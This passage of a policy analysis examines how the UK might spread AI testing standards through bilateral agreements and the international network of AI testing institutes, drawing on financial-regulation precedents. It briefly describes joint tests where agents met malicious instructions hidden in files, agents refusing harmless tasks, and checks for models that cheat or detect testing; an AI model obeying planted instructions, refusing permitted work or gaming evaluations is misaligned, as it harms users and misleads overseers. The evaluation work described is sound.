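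Nobody can yet check the most confident part of this forecast, because the EU has postponed the rules it covers. In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The Korean journalist Song (2026) reports in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* that requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2028. Song also reports an estimated compliance cost of €29,300 per system per year, which companies will still have to pay once the rules apply.

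The package narrowed the Act in places. It exempts machinery from the Act's direct application and allows the EU to limit the Act where laws on particular products, including medical devices, already contain similar requirements (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Siegmann and Anderljung had listed medical devices among the most likely candidates for a Brussels effect.

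Other rules went ahead. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight practices banned since February 2025 and a ninth banned from December 2026, the use of AI to generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material. The omnibus also cut the grace period for making AI-generated content identifiable from six months to three. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that enforcement powers and transparency duties were active by September.

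Critics disagree about what the package achieved. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels has only gained time. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. The delay itself is a problem for a leading state, because a government that was considering a similar law now has a good reason to wait and see what the EU finally enforces.

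Some evidence suggests that companies outside the EU are paying attention to the AI Act. The Thomson Reuters Foundation sampled almost 3,000 companies and found that nearly half of those citing the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. American companies were the largest group of these, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. Having headquarters abroad doesn't by itself exempt a company from the Act, though Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) describes these foreign companies as having no legal obligation to follow it. *EU-AI Act Enforcement Set to Reach Beyond Europe* (Rossi, 2026) explains that the rules cover any company whose AI systems or outputs reach EU users, so an American company may cite the Act simply because it has customers in Germany. Citing the Act also doesn't show that a company has changed its products to comply,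 least of all those it sells outside the EU, in Brazil for example.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found much less evidence of a Brussels effect in providers' privacy policies. Only one provider, the French company Mistral, explicitly referred to the AI Act, and it did so in a supplementary document. Providers still widely used the vocabulary of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. These findings are only weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because most compliance with the AI Act would appear outside privacy policies and the researchers did their work before many of the Act's duties applied.

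Imitation by governments seems limited so far. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* cites Chile as a country emulating the Act, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the Act as becoming a model, much as the GDPR did. But the study of privacy policies found few imitators, and Gillani (2025), in *On the Eighth Day of Data… AI Regulation*, did not see a Brussels effect in AI regulation that year. New York modelled its revised definition of a critical incident on California's.

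More laws may follow once the high-risk rules apply. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how this could happen in a small country. Exporters comply to keep their EU customers and then lobby their own government to impose the same rules on competitors that sell only at home. Critics such as ITIF, in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), object that this spreads rules without democratic participation by the people who have to live under them.

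As of December 2026, the 2022 forecast looks too optimistic about governments copying the EU's AI rules, and its predictions about companies look unproven. Even the EU's large market has not made those rules the obvious choice for everyone else, and the UK is trying to lead with a much smaller market.

### When others copy unprompted and when they need pressure

Market size alone can't explain why some of a country's rules spread easily while others meet resistance. Simmons explained this difference for financial regulation in the 1980s and 1990s, when the United States and the UK dominated the field. She considered whether other countries would gain by copying a new rule, and whether their failure to copy it would harm the dominant financial centre (a negative externality).

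| Rule | Do others gain by copying? | Does refusal harm the dominant centre? | How the rule spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum bank capital | Yes | Yes | Market pressure and technical assistance |
| Money laundering | No | Yes | Political pressure through an international body |
| Company accounts | Yes | Little | Companies seeking American investors |
| Sharing information on securities fraud | No | Somewhat | Bilateral agreements |

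Bank capital is the money a bank holds against losses. The US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on a common way of calculating how much a bank needed, and the central bankers of the G-10, a group of rich countries, adopted similar guidelines in December 1987. By some accounts, Japan, Germany and France agreed because they feared their banks would fall short of the standards in New York and London. Countries outside the group followed, though they didn't have to, because a bank under looser rules risked looking unsafe. By 1994, 92% of the 129 countries in one survey reported using a similar approach. Simmons acknowledged that the figures might be exaggerated, but took them as a sign that countries wanted to copy the rule.

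Holding out against money-laundering rules, by contrast, became more profitable as more countries adopted them, because a country with strict banking secrecy could then attract more business. Congress tried to pressure the holdouts by letting the president cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the American clearing system, but this had few tangible results. The OECD countries then created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to review countries' laws and embarrass the laggards. Turkey changed its law under this pressure, but few countries accepted the American practice of reporting every cash transaction above $10,000.

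The United States needed hardly any diplomacy to spread its accounting rules. Foreign companies that wanted to list their shares in New York had to restate their accounts under American rules, and many did, even though this could be painful. Daimler-Benz's 1993 profit of 615 million Deutschmarks became a loss of 1.8 billion. An international accounting committee existed, but Simmons thought it mainly gave American standards a multilateral appearance.

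She admitted that information sharing about fraud fit her framework least well. The framework predicted little harmonisation, yet by the end of 1997 American regulators had more than 90 bilateral agreements and British regulators had 45. She concluded that she had probably underestimated the harm from non-cooperation, and that bilateral deals were an easy way to deal with it.

Simmons chose the four cases to illustrate her framework, so they are a weak test of it. She also assumed that the dominant centre would keep its rule even if others declined to follow. That assumption was reasonable for American finance, but the EU has just postponed its own AI rules amid worries about competitiveness. No single jurisdiction has a position in AI regulation as secure as the one New York and London had in finance.

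Her two questions are still useful, but their answers differ between AI safety standards. Test methods probably resemble bank capital rules. A country that copies a good test learns about models its own people use, and the leading state benefits when others find dangers it has missed, so technical assistance may be enough.

Limits on the release of dangerous models look more like money-laundering rules. A country that refuses them may attract developers, and becomes more attractive as others sign up. The harm is also hard to contain, because anyone can copy an open-weight model across borders once it is public. On Simmons's account, common limits would need sustained political pressure, probably through an international body with the power to inspect and penalise. The United States struggled to achieve this for money-laundering rules, even with the dollar's central role in global finance.

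### What a state without a large market can expect

The UK can reasonably expect other governments to adopt its test methods when the methods are good, available early and cheap to use. It won't need to do much to enforce them, because a partner that abandons them on its own can no longer compare its results with everyone else's. The UK's position will be strongest on new questions that no larger power has answered yet, such as how to test a capability that appeared only months ago.

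To keep this position, the leading state should also expect to keep making concessions to partners and updating its methods. A partner that can get a similar method from Washington or Beijing will want training, access or changes to the text, and a method that AISI stops updating will soon be of little use to anyone. Concessions are easier to make to a few important partners than to dozens, which is a reason to begin with countries that others are likely to follow.

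The UK can't expect to force a reluctant government to restrict its own developers, or an American company to follow rules that aren't legally binding. It also hasn't passed an AI law that others could copy.

The UK's best chance of reaching unwilling companies is through a larger partner's market. In the 1980s the Bank of England wrote its capital rules with the Federal Reserve, so it did not have to spread them alone. If the EU or the United States wrote a British test method into its own rules, developers would have to use it to sell there. But the larger partner would then decide which parts of the method to keep, and whether to consult the UK before changing them.

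## Bilateral agreements

A leading state that wants to begin with a few important partners usually signs agreements with one government at a time. For AI testing, these are normally memoranda of understanding (MoUs) or joint statements, which record what the two governments intend to do but are not legally binding.

The signatories' intent, more than the title, determines whether an international text is binding, so officials choose the wording carefully. They write that "parties" "shall" act in a treaty, but tend to write that "participants" "intend" to act in a memorandum of understanding (MoU). The UK–US technology agreement of September 2025, which the White House published as a *Memorandum of Understanding*, follows the MoU pattern. It creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend money. Either government can leave by written notice, which takes effect after 180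 days if the two can't agree on a date.

An MoU can't override domestic law either. If a statute bars an institute from sharing a developer's secrets, the institute still can't share them after ministers sign an MoU. Governments accept these limits partly because MoUs are quick. The British government must normally present a treaty to Parliament before ratifying it, but ministers can sign an MoU without doing so. A government that ignores an MoU may lose the other government's trust and help, but it hasn't broken international law.

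### How an agreement could change a partner's rules

Suppose the UK signs an MoU with a country that has a small new testing institute and no law on frontier AI. Cooperation might then develop in five steps.

1. **Information sharing.** AISI warns the partner that a new model can break into a common type of hospital computer. The partner's health ministry can alert hospitals the same day, without changing any rules.
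2. **Shared test methods.** The partner's institute installs AISI's software and runs the same tasks. Its working practice changes, and the two institutes can compare results.
3. **Staff exchange.** Written instructions leave a lot out, such as how to tell whether a model failed a task for lack of skill or because the testing software broke. The partner's staff learn this by working beside experienced testers.
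4. **Joint evaluations.** Both institutes test the same unreleased model. Where their results differ, they can look for the reason in their methods. The partner may also get to test a model that the developer would not have shown it otherwise.
5. **Common positions in larger forums.** The two governments propose their method to a standards body and support each other in the negotiations.

The partner's law changes only if somebody with legal authority acts on the cooperation, for example if the health ministry forbids hospitals to buy models that fail the shared test. The ministry could do this as soon as the partner's institute had adopted the test, though a careful ministry would probably wait for joint evaluations to show that it works. If a standards body then adopted the test, World Trade Organization rules would give the partner another reason to use it.

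Sometimes a partner country has given the authority to change its AI rules to another body. In the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, the German minister, Karsten Wildberger, notes that the cooperation reflects Germany's EU membership and the powers of the EU AI Office. Germany can adopt British test methods in its own institute, but it can't change the duties the EU places on developers of general-purpose models, so the UK would have to persuade the EU to change them. The UK and the EU were discussing a "digital partnership" on AI and cybersecurity in November, according to *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026).

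### What the UK has agreed

The UK has announced AI safety cooperation with at least eight countries since early 2024. The table lists the main agreements and the joint tests known to have come from them.

| Date | Partner | What the governments plan to do | Treatment of standards | Published joint tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | France | Joint safety research by AISI and Inria, a French research institute | No commitment known | None known |
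| April 2024 | United States | Share information, run at least one joint test, explore staff exchanges | Common approach to testing | At least two, in late 2024 |
| May 2024, renewed October 2026 | Canada | Share information, explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests | Interoperable standards; priorities for common international ones | None known |
| November 2024 | Singapore | Joint research, information sharing, joint testing frameworks | Work on international safety standards | None known |
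| September 2025 | United States | Study the most advanced models, exchange staff | Best practice in measurement and standards development | None known |
| May 2026 | Australia | Share information, joint research, possible staff exchanges | International best practice for testing | None known |
| June 2026 | Japan | Cooperate on the science of evaluation | Coordination on international standards and regulation | None known |
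| 2026 | Germany | Share best practice, align research priorities | No commitment to common standards | None known |
| November 2026 | Norway | Share testing practice and knowledge of risks | More interoperable governance | None known |

None of these announcements obliges a partner to adopt a British method. The agreement with Singapore contains the strongest promises about testing. The two institutes plan to develop testing frameworks together, and Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) also mentions a framework for intellectual property. That matters because two institutes that build a test together need to know whether each may share it with others.

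The UK's joint statement with Norway is among the weakest. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers promise only to "explore" cooperation, subject to available resources, and AI testing appears alongside computer chips and defence. The announcement with France also covered much more than AI. The UK government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association* (2024) announced £800,000 to support joint bids for research funding generally.

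Partners have their own reasons to sign. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says cooperation will help Australia draw on foreign expertise and build its technical ability. Australia was still setting up its AI Safety Institute when ministers signed. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* gives more attention to developing international best practice and to possible staff exchanges, which the Australian summary does not mention. Under the UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership*, Japan obtained British support for an AI summit it hopes to host after Switzerland's in 2027.

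Demand seems to have grown after AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that "many other countries" wanted to learn from the institute and that the UK would work with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The agreements with Australia, Japan and Norway and the Canadian renewal came in the following seven months. Alarm about Mythos may have motivated these governments as much as admiration for AISI.

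### What the joint tests produced

The April 2024 agreement with the United States has the clearest results. The two countries' AI safety institutes planned to build a common approach to testing and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Within eight months they had gone further, testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

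The institutes chose the same broad subjects but mostly used different tests. To test hacking ability, the Americans used 40 public challenges. The British used 47, 32 of them private, and sorted them by the skill they required. The table compares each model's score with that of the best rival tested. The British figures are for challenges at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

| Model | American test: model / best rival | British test: model / best rival |
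|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% / 35% | 36% / 29% |
| o1 | 45% / 35% | 46% / 46% |

The American test put Sonnet slightly behind its best rival, while the British test put it ahead. The American test also gave o1 a lead, but the British test found a tie, and on easier challenges it put o1 behind by 79% to 90%. Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. A score of 45% on 40 challenges has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and o1's ten-point lead in the American test amounts to four challenges. The institutes warned in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

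By the end of 2024, the agreement had produced some shared practice but no common test. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe running independent tests of o1 while helping each other to improve their methods and interpret the findings. US AISI had also adapted its hacking challenges to work with Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. This is good evidence that the American institute found a British tool useful, but weaker evidence that the agreement had an effect, because Inspect is open source and anyone can use it without an MoU.

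The American institute published its findings on Sonnet's biological abilities, but AISI withheld its own. Such secrecy can be sensible, since a detailed account of what a model knows about dangerous biology could help an attacker. But it also means that other governments can't check the British result unless they have a secure way to receive it.

### The Canadian renewal

When Canada and the UK renewed their partnership in October 2026, they addressed this problem with a plan to send sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes are the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. Their officials already have security clearances, protected computer systems and rules for handling one another's secrets, so two AI institutes don't have to create these from scratch.

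The drawback is that most of the UK's other AI partners are outside the group. If AISI changed a biology test because of a secret finding, it could explain the change fully to Canada but perhaps not to Japan, Germany or Singapore. Those three governments would then have to take the new test partly on trust.

The Cabinet Office says the governments also plan to develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". The plan is looser than mutual recognition, because neither country has agreed to accept the other's test results in place of its own. A developer might give both countries the same records of who can access its model's weights, but each country would still decide separately whether the developer's security was good enough.

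The two governments will also identify subjects on which they want common international standards. This is closer to harmonisation, but so far they have agreed only to list their priorities. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) gives no deadline for the list or for any standard that might follow.

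The renewal shows mixed progress since the original agreement. In May 2024, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the governments said they would put measures in place for staff exchanges and secondments. More than two years later they were still "exploring" staff exchanges. The 2024 statement also gave the Canadian institute a share of AISI's priority access to British computing power for joint research, which the renewal does not mention. The text on standards has become more specific. In 2024 the governments mainly promised to exchange information about their work, but they now intend to develop interoperable standards together.

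Canada has also taken the initiative on AI safety. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on the subject in September 2026, a few weeks before he went to London to announce the renewal.

### The unfinished technology deal with Washington

The UK and the United States signed a much broader agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, on 18 September 2025. It covers nuclear energy and quantum computing as well as AI. Under one clause, AISI and its American counterpart are to work towards best practice in measurement and standards, study the most advanced models and exchange staff.

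The two governments agreed that the deal would become operative "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, so a dispute about farming could hold up work on AI testing. In December 2025 the United States suspended the deal. American officials were frustrated by Britain's reluctance to change its rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported the British account, which was that Washington had sought trade concessions outside the technology partnership.

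Talks had restarted by February 2026. The revival was still only partial in late October, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). The governments had not settled their disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. The deal is therefore signed but not fully in operation. The institutes can presumably continue under their 2024 agreement, because the later deal does not change existing agreements.

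That cooperation suffered a setback in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". The request may be why Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from AISI that month.

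When UK AISI announced the 2024 agreement, it listed sharing access to models among the aims. The White House's request conflicted with that aim and was enough on its own to interrupt AISI's access, but the UK had no legal remedy. Washington reversed its position in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). AISI regained its access after an interruption of 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

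### Insider trading

The UK's AI agreements are mostly too new to show whether bilateral cooperation changes a partner's law, but financial regulators have tried something similar for much longer. Since the early 1980s, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used MoUs to get help from foreign regulators, especially with insider trading (trading shares on confidential information about a company). If a suspect had traded through a foreign bank, the SEC often needed records that only a foreign authority could obtain.

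Switzerland shows how a bilateral agreement could lead to a new law. Swiss authorities could generally help foreign investigators only if the conduct was also a crime in Switzerland, and insider trading as such was not. Under a 1982 MoU, the United States and Switzerland relied on a private agreement among Swiss banks as a stopgap. A Swiss law against insider trading took effect in 1988. The MoU had not required the Swiss parliament to pass it, but each new American request was a reminder that Switzerland lacked such a law.

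In their 2010 article *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, Bach and Newman found that ties to the SEC made countries more likely to reform their regulation of insider trading. They used event-history analysis, a statistical method that follows many countries year by year and estimates what makes a change more likely in those that have not yet made it.

This is better evidence than a single success story, but it can't fully rule out that causation ran the other way, since a government that already planned to ban insider trading had more reason to seek an agreement with the SEC. The same problem arises with AI. Germany decided to create its AI safety and security institute in June 2026. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) traces that decision to a commitment Germany made at an international summit in 2024. It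 would be wrong to credit the UK's bilateral statement with Germany for the institute.

Countries can also pass laws without enforcing them. The finance scholars Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had insider-trading laws by the end of 1998, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under them. A partner could likewise formally adopt a British AI test but seldom run it.

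AI safety shares some of the conditions that helped the SEC. The work is technical, one agency has more experience than most of its partners, and problems cross borders. But the SEC had legal powers and oversaw a market that foreign companies badly wanted to enter. It also needed particular evidence from its partners, which gave both sides a regular reason to use the agreements. AISI has no investigative powers to offer in return for help, and many of its partners have no frontier developer whose records it might need. Insider trading was also a fairly stable problem, whereas an AI test may need replacing within months. AI agreements can therefore probably spread working methods more easily than they can spread laws.

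### Bank capital

The other precedent is the bank-capital agreement that American regulators and the Bank of England reached in January 1987. It became an international standard in July 1988, when the Basel committee issued its final accord. Banks had until the end of 1992 to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets.

The committee had been discussing capital for years with limited success. Ethan Kapstein, a political scientist, explained the difficulty as a "regulator's dilemma". When a government makes its banks hold more capital, they become safer but less able to compete with foreign banks under looser rules. The agreement between Washington and London made it harder for other countries to hold out. Kapstein gave some credit to the regulators' growing consensus on what made a bank safe, but he thought American and British power also mattered.

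Oatley and Nabors took a harsher view in their 1998 article *Redistributive Cooperation*. In their account, American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who were angry about helping the banks after the Latin American debt crisis, without putting American banks at a disadvantage. An international standard let them do both by shifting part of the cost to foreign banks, especially Japanese ones. Japan accepted under threat of losing access to the two main financial centres.

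Japan still won a concession in return for its agreement. The final accord let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of their capital, which suited Japanese banks with large share portfolios. The two founders had accepted a less strict standard so that it would apply more widely. When Japanese share prices fell after 1989, some of the capital counted this way disappeared.

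Governments face a version of the regulator's dilemma in AI, because delaying a dangerous model puts their own developers at a disadvantage. There are also few frontier developers, so an agreement between the countries that host them would cover much of the industry. But the UK and the United States were both major banking centres in 1987, whereas the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. The UK brings testing skill to the partnership and the United States brings the companies and the larger market, so they could not make the same joint threat as in 1987. The White House also showed in September that it could use its power over developers against the UK.

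Measurement is a further obstacle. Under the Basel rules, a bank with £100 million of risk-weighted assets needed £8 million of capital, which a supervisor could check in its accounts. Governments have no equivalent figure for the safety of an AI model. Even the two closest testing partners ran different hacking challenges in 2024 and disagreed about which models were ahead. They would need a more reliable common measure before they could offer one to other governments.

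### One country at the centre

Bilateral agreements are an efficient way for the UK to reach many countries. It needs eight agreements to connect with eight partners, whereas connecting all nine countries to one another would take 36. Critics of hub-and-spoke arrangements, in which one state is at the centre and the others deal mainly with it, object that this efficiency also gives the central state too much influence.

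Suppose Japan, Germany and Norway each want more tests in their own languages. If each asks AISI separately, only AISI knows about all three requests. It can tell each country that the change is too expensive to make for one partner, and none of them will discover that two others want the same kind of change. This can happen without bad faith, since AISI's staff may deal with the requests in different months.

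In practice the UK has no such hold over its partners. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reports an agreement between two of them that does not include the UK, and the UK–Germany statement explicitly leaves both countries free to work with others. The UK is also the more dependent partner in its relationship with the US. BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* argues that the suspension of the technology deal showed that the UK needed it more than the US did. AISI attracts partners partly through its early access to American models, so trouble between the UK and the US could weaken AISI's position with its other partners.

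The complaint that these agreements produce only announcements is more convincing. The UK has eight partners, but only one is known to have published joint tests under a bilateral agreement. Several agreements are less than a year old and deserve more time, but two years into the agreement with Canada, the two governments were still exploring staff exchanges. Ministers have an incentive to sign such agreements whatever happens next, because signing gives them a successful visit for almost no effort.

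Supporters can reply that bilateral work builds capacity faster than negotiations among dozens of governments. The first joint test with the Americans came out seven months after the agreement, whereas a formal standard usually takes years. Ten other countries have created organisations like AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and several national institutes already use Inspect. For a new institute such as Australia's, working software and a few weeks with experienced testers could be more useful than taking part in a large negotiation.

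This reply is convincing where the partners share staff, software or access, and so far the public evidence of that is much better for the United States than for the others. The reply is also about speed, and a partner that learns quickly may decide to write its own tests. That could still make AI safer, since different tests can catch different flaws, but it would not give the UK a common standard. For that, the partners would have to compare methods with one another as well as with the UK. Japan, Germany and Norway would then soon find that they all want more languages.

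## The network of government testing institutes

The UK's partners can already compare methods with one another through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose members are the AI testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union. No treaty created the Network, and it can't make its members do anything.

Political scientists call this kind of group a transgovernmental network, meaning agencies of different states that work together without a treaty and mostly without going through their foreign ministries. The lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter, who did much to popularise the idea, distinguished networks that share information, networks that help members enforce their laws, and networks that harmonise rules. The AI Network shares information and has cautiously begun to harmonise methods, but it does not help members enforce their laws.

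In his 2002 article *The Architecture of International Cooperation*, Kal Raustiala argued that such networks also export regulation. He studied securities, competition and environmental regulators, including the SEC and its foreign partners. Experienced agencies trained newer ones and gave them ready-made rules, and each country that adopted an approach made it more attractive to others. The rules spread mainly from powerful states to weaker ones, and the United States was the leading exporter. His findings are encouraging for a government that hopes to lead through expertise, but the UK shares the AI Network with the United States, which can export its methods in the same way.

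### From San Francisco to Seoul

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the Network at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and it held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States, and the membership has not changed since. China had attended the Bletchley summit a year earlier, which made it "notable by its absence", as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* put it.

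The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, listed four priorities in its founding mission statement: research, common practice in testing, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The US institute was the first chair. The American fact sheet for the launch, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, expressed the hope that members would "harmonize approaches" and avoid a patchwork of global rules. Members also agreed on six qualities that risk assessments of advanced models should have, such as being comprehensive and reproducible. They adopted a research agenda for AI-generated fakes, for which governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million.

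At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network took its present name, which drops the word "safety", and focused its work on the science of measurement. The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this role as "helping shape" members' work on rigorous measurement, which sounds more like convening and drafting than directing.

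Two months later the Network published a list of points its members agreed on. Most were uncontroversial, for example that evaluators should state their objectives, report their methods and consider different languages. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists what members had not settled, including how much testers should disclose and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the Network marked the completion of its first guidance document. According to UK AISI, Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a paper on one of the open questions, so the UK isn't the only member supplying ideas.

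### Three rounds of joint testing

The Network ran three joint testing exercises before it wrote guidance. They were meant to compare methods, not to decide whether any model was safe.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders** | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (hacking) |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four, unnamed |
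| **Tasks** | School maths, reading, multilingual questions | Safeguards against five kinds of harm; hacking | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents; hacking |
| **Languages** | 14, in one test | 10, in the safeguards test | 9, in the fraud and leaks test |
| **Members involved** | Three ran tests, others advised | All ten | All except the US |

The first exercise showed how easily competent testers can disagree. The three leading institutes each gave Llama the same set of school maths problems. The Americans scored it at 96.4% and the British at 94.8%, but Singapore got 89.9%, which would mean nearly three times as many mistakes as the Americans found. The institutes compared their code and logs, and traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the way the software picked out the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to the International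 Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

Fixing code could not reconcile the scores on the reading test, because the institutes had deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The British institute gave it basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore's institute added four worked examples and got 77.5. The American institute told the model to reason step by step, spent time refining its instructions, and got 82.7. All three scores are legitimate measurements of the same model, but if a law required a score of 80, the model would pass only in the American institute's test.

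In the second exercise, members tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran them through two models, and native speakers checked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. English usually did slightly better, and every other language came within about 10–15% of it. On privacy, though, English was about eight percentage points worse than the best other language for one model and 14 points worse for the other. A government that tested only in English could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well safeguards work in other languages.

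A third AI model also graded the answers, and it was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. It often passed an answer because the answer began with a warning, even though harmful advice followed. When asked about running a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair, the tested model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The AI grader passed this answer, but the human grader did not.

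The shared prompts also relied on legal assumptions that did not hold everywhere. One was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the same prompt did not test for infringement under Canadian law.

For the hacking tests in the same exercise, members agreed on their prompts in advance and all used Inspect, the British testing software. This saved them much of the work they had done in November to reconcile results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

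The third exercise covered AI agents. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Not all failures were dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, couldn't use the tools. Each language had only 156 tasks, each run once, so a pass rate of 46% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and small gaps between languages could be due to chance.

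Automated grading did worse here than in the second exercise, although the two aren't directly comparable. One AI grader disagreed with humans on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

In the hacking tests, members changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results. The EU's AI Office ran these tests alongside the UK and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The choice of task set had the largest effect. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce barely helped. Uncertainty stopped falling after about five attempts per task, so a small institute could save a good deal of computing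 time by stopping there.

Turning these findings into rules would be risky. Prompting made no significant difference to the hacking results in July 2025, but it probably accounted for most of a nine-point gap in the reading test eight months earlier. In other hacking tests, AISI has found that larger budgets do raise success rates. The settings a standard needs to fix seem to depend on the model and the task, so the Network would have to keep running tests like these.

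The Network may not be giving all its members regular practice at testing AI models. It published three joint exercises in eight months, but when Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for a later one in November 2026 for *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, they found none from the next sixteen months. Members may have run tests without publishing them. The paper also reports that the leaders of each exercise ran the models and built the tools for analysis, while there is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three. Such members can contribute languages and tasks but get less practice at testing.

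### The July 2026 guidance

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a 20-page guide for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models independently of the developers. It covers automated tests made from existing sets of questions (benchmarks) and describes the evaluator's work in order.

- **Objectives.** Evaluators decide why they are testing and define the ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions.
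- **Choice of benchmark.** They look for one that fits that definition, is neither too easy nor too hard, and is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.
- **Comparability.** They score every model's answers by the same criteria. They may prompt models differently if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best.
- **Capability elicitation.** They adjust prompts and settings until the model shows the level of ability that the test is meant to measure, and record every change.
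- **Running and debugging.** They keep full logs, check AI graders against human ones, and look for models that cheat (for example by finding the answers online) or seem to recognise that they are in a test.

The guide's most specific advice is about elicitation. An evaluator who adjusts prompts and reports results on the same questions will tend to overstate the model's ability. The guide therefore suggests using two to five questions for exploration, then splitting the rest, with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. This makes the result fairer but much less precise. A 200-question benchmark might leave 47 questions for the final test. If the model gets half of them right, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for all 200. The guide calls the split a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions matters more, but it doesn't set a minimum.

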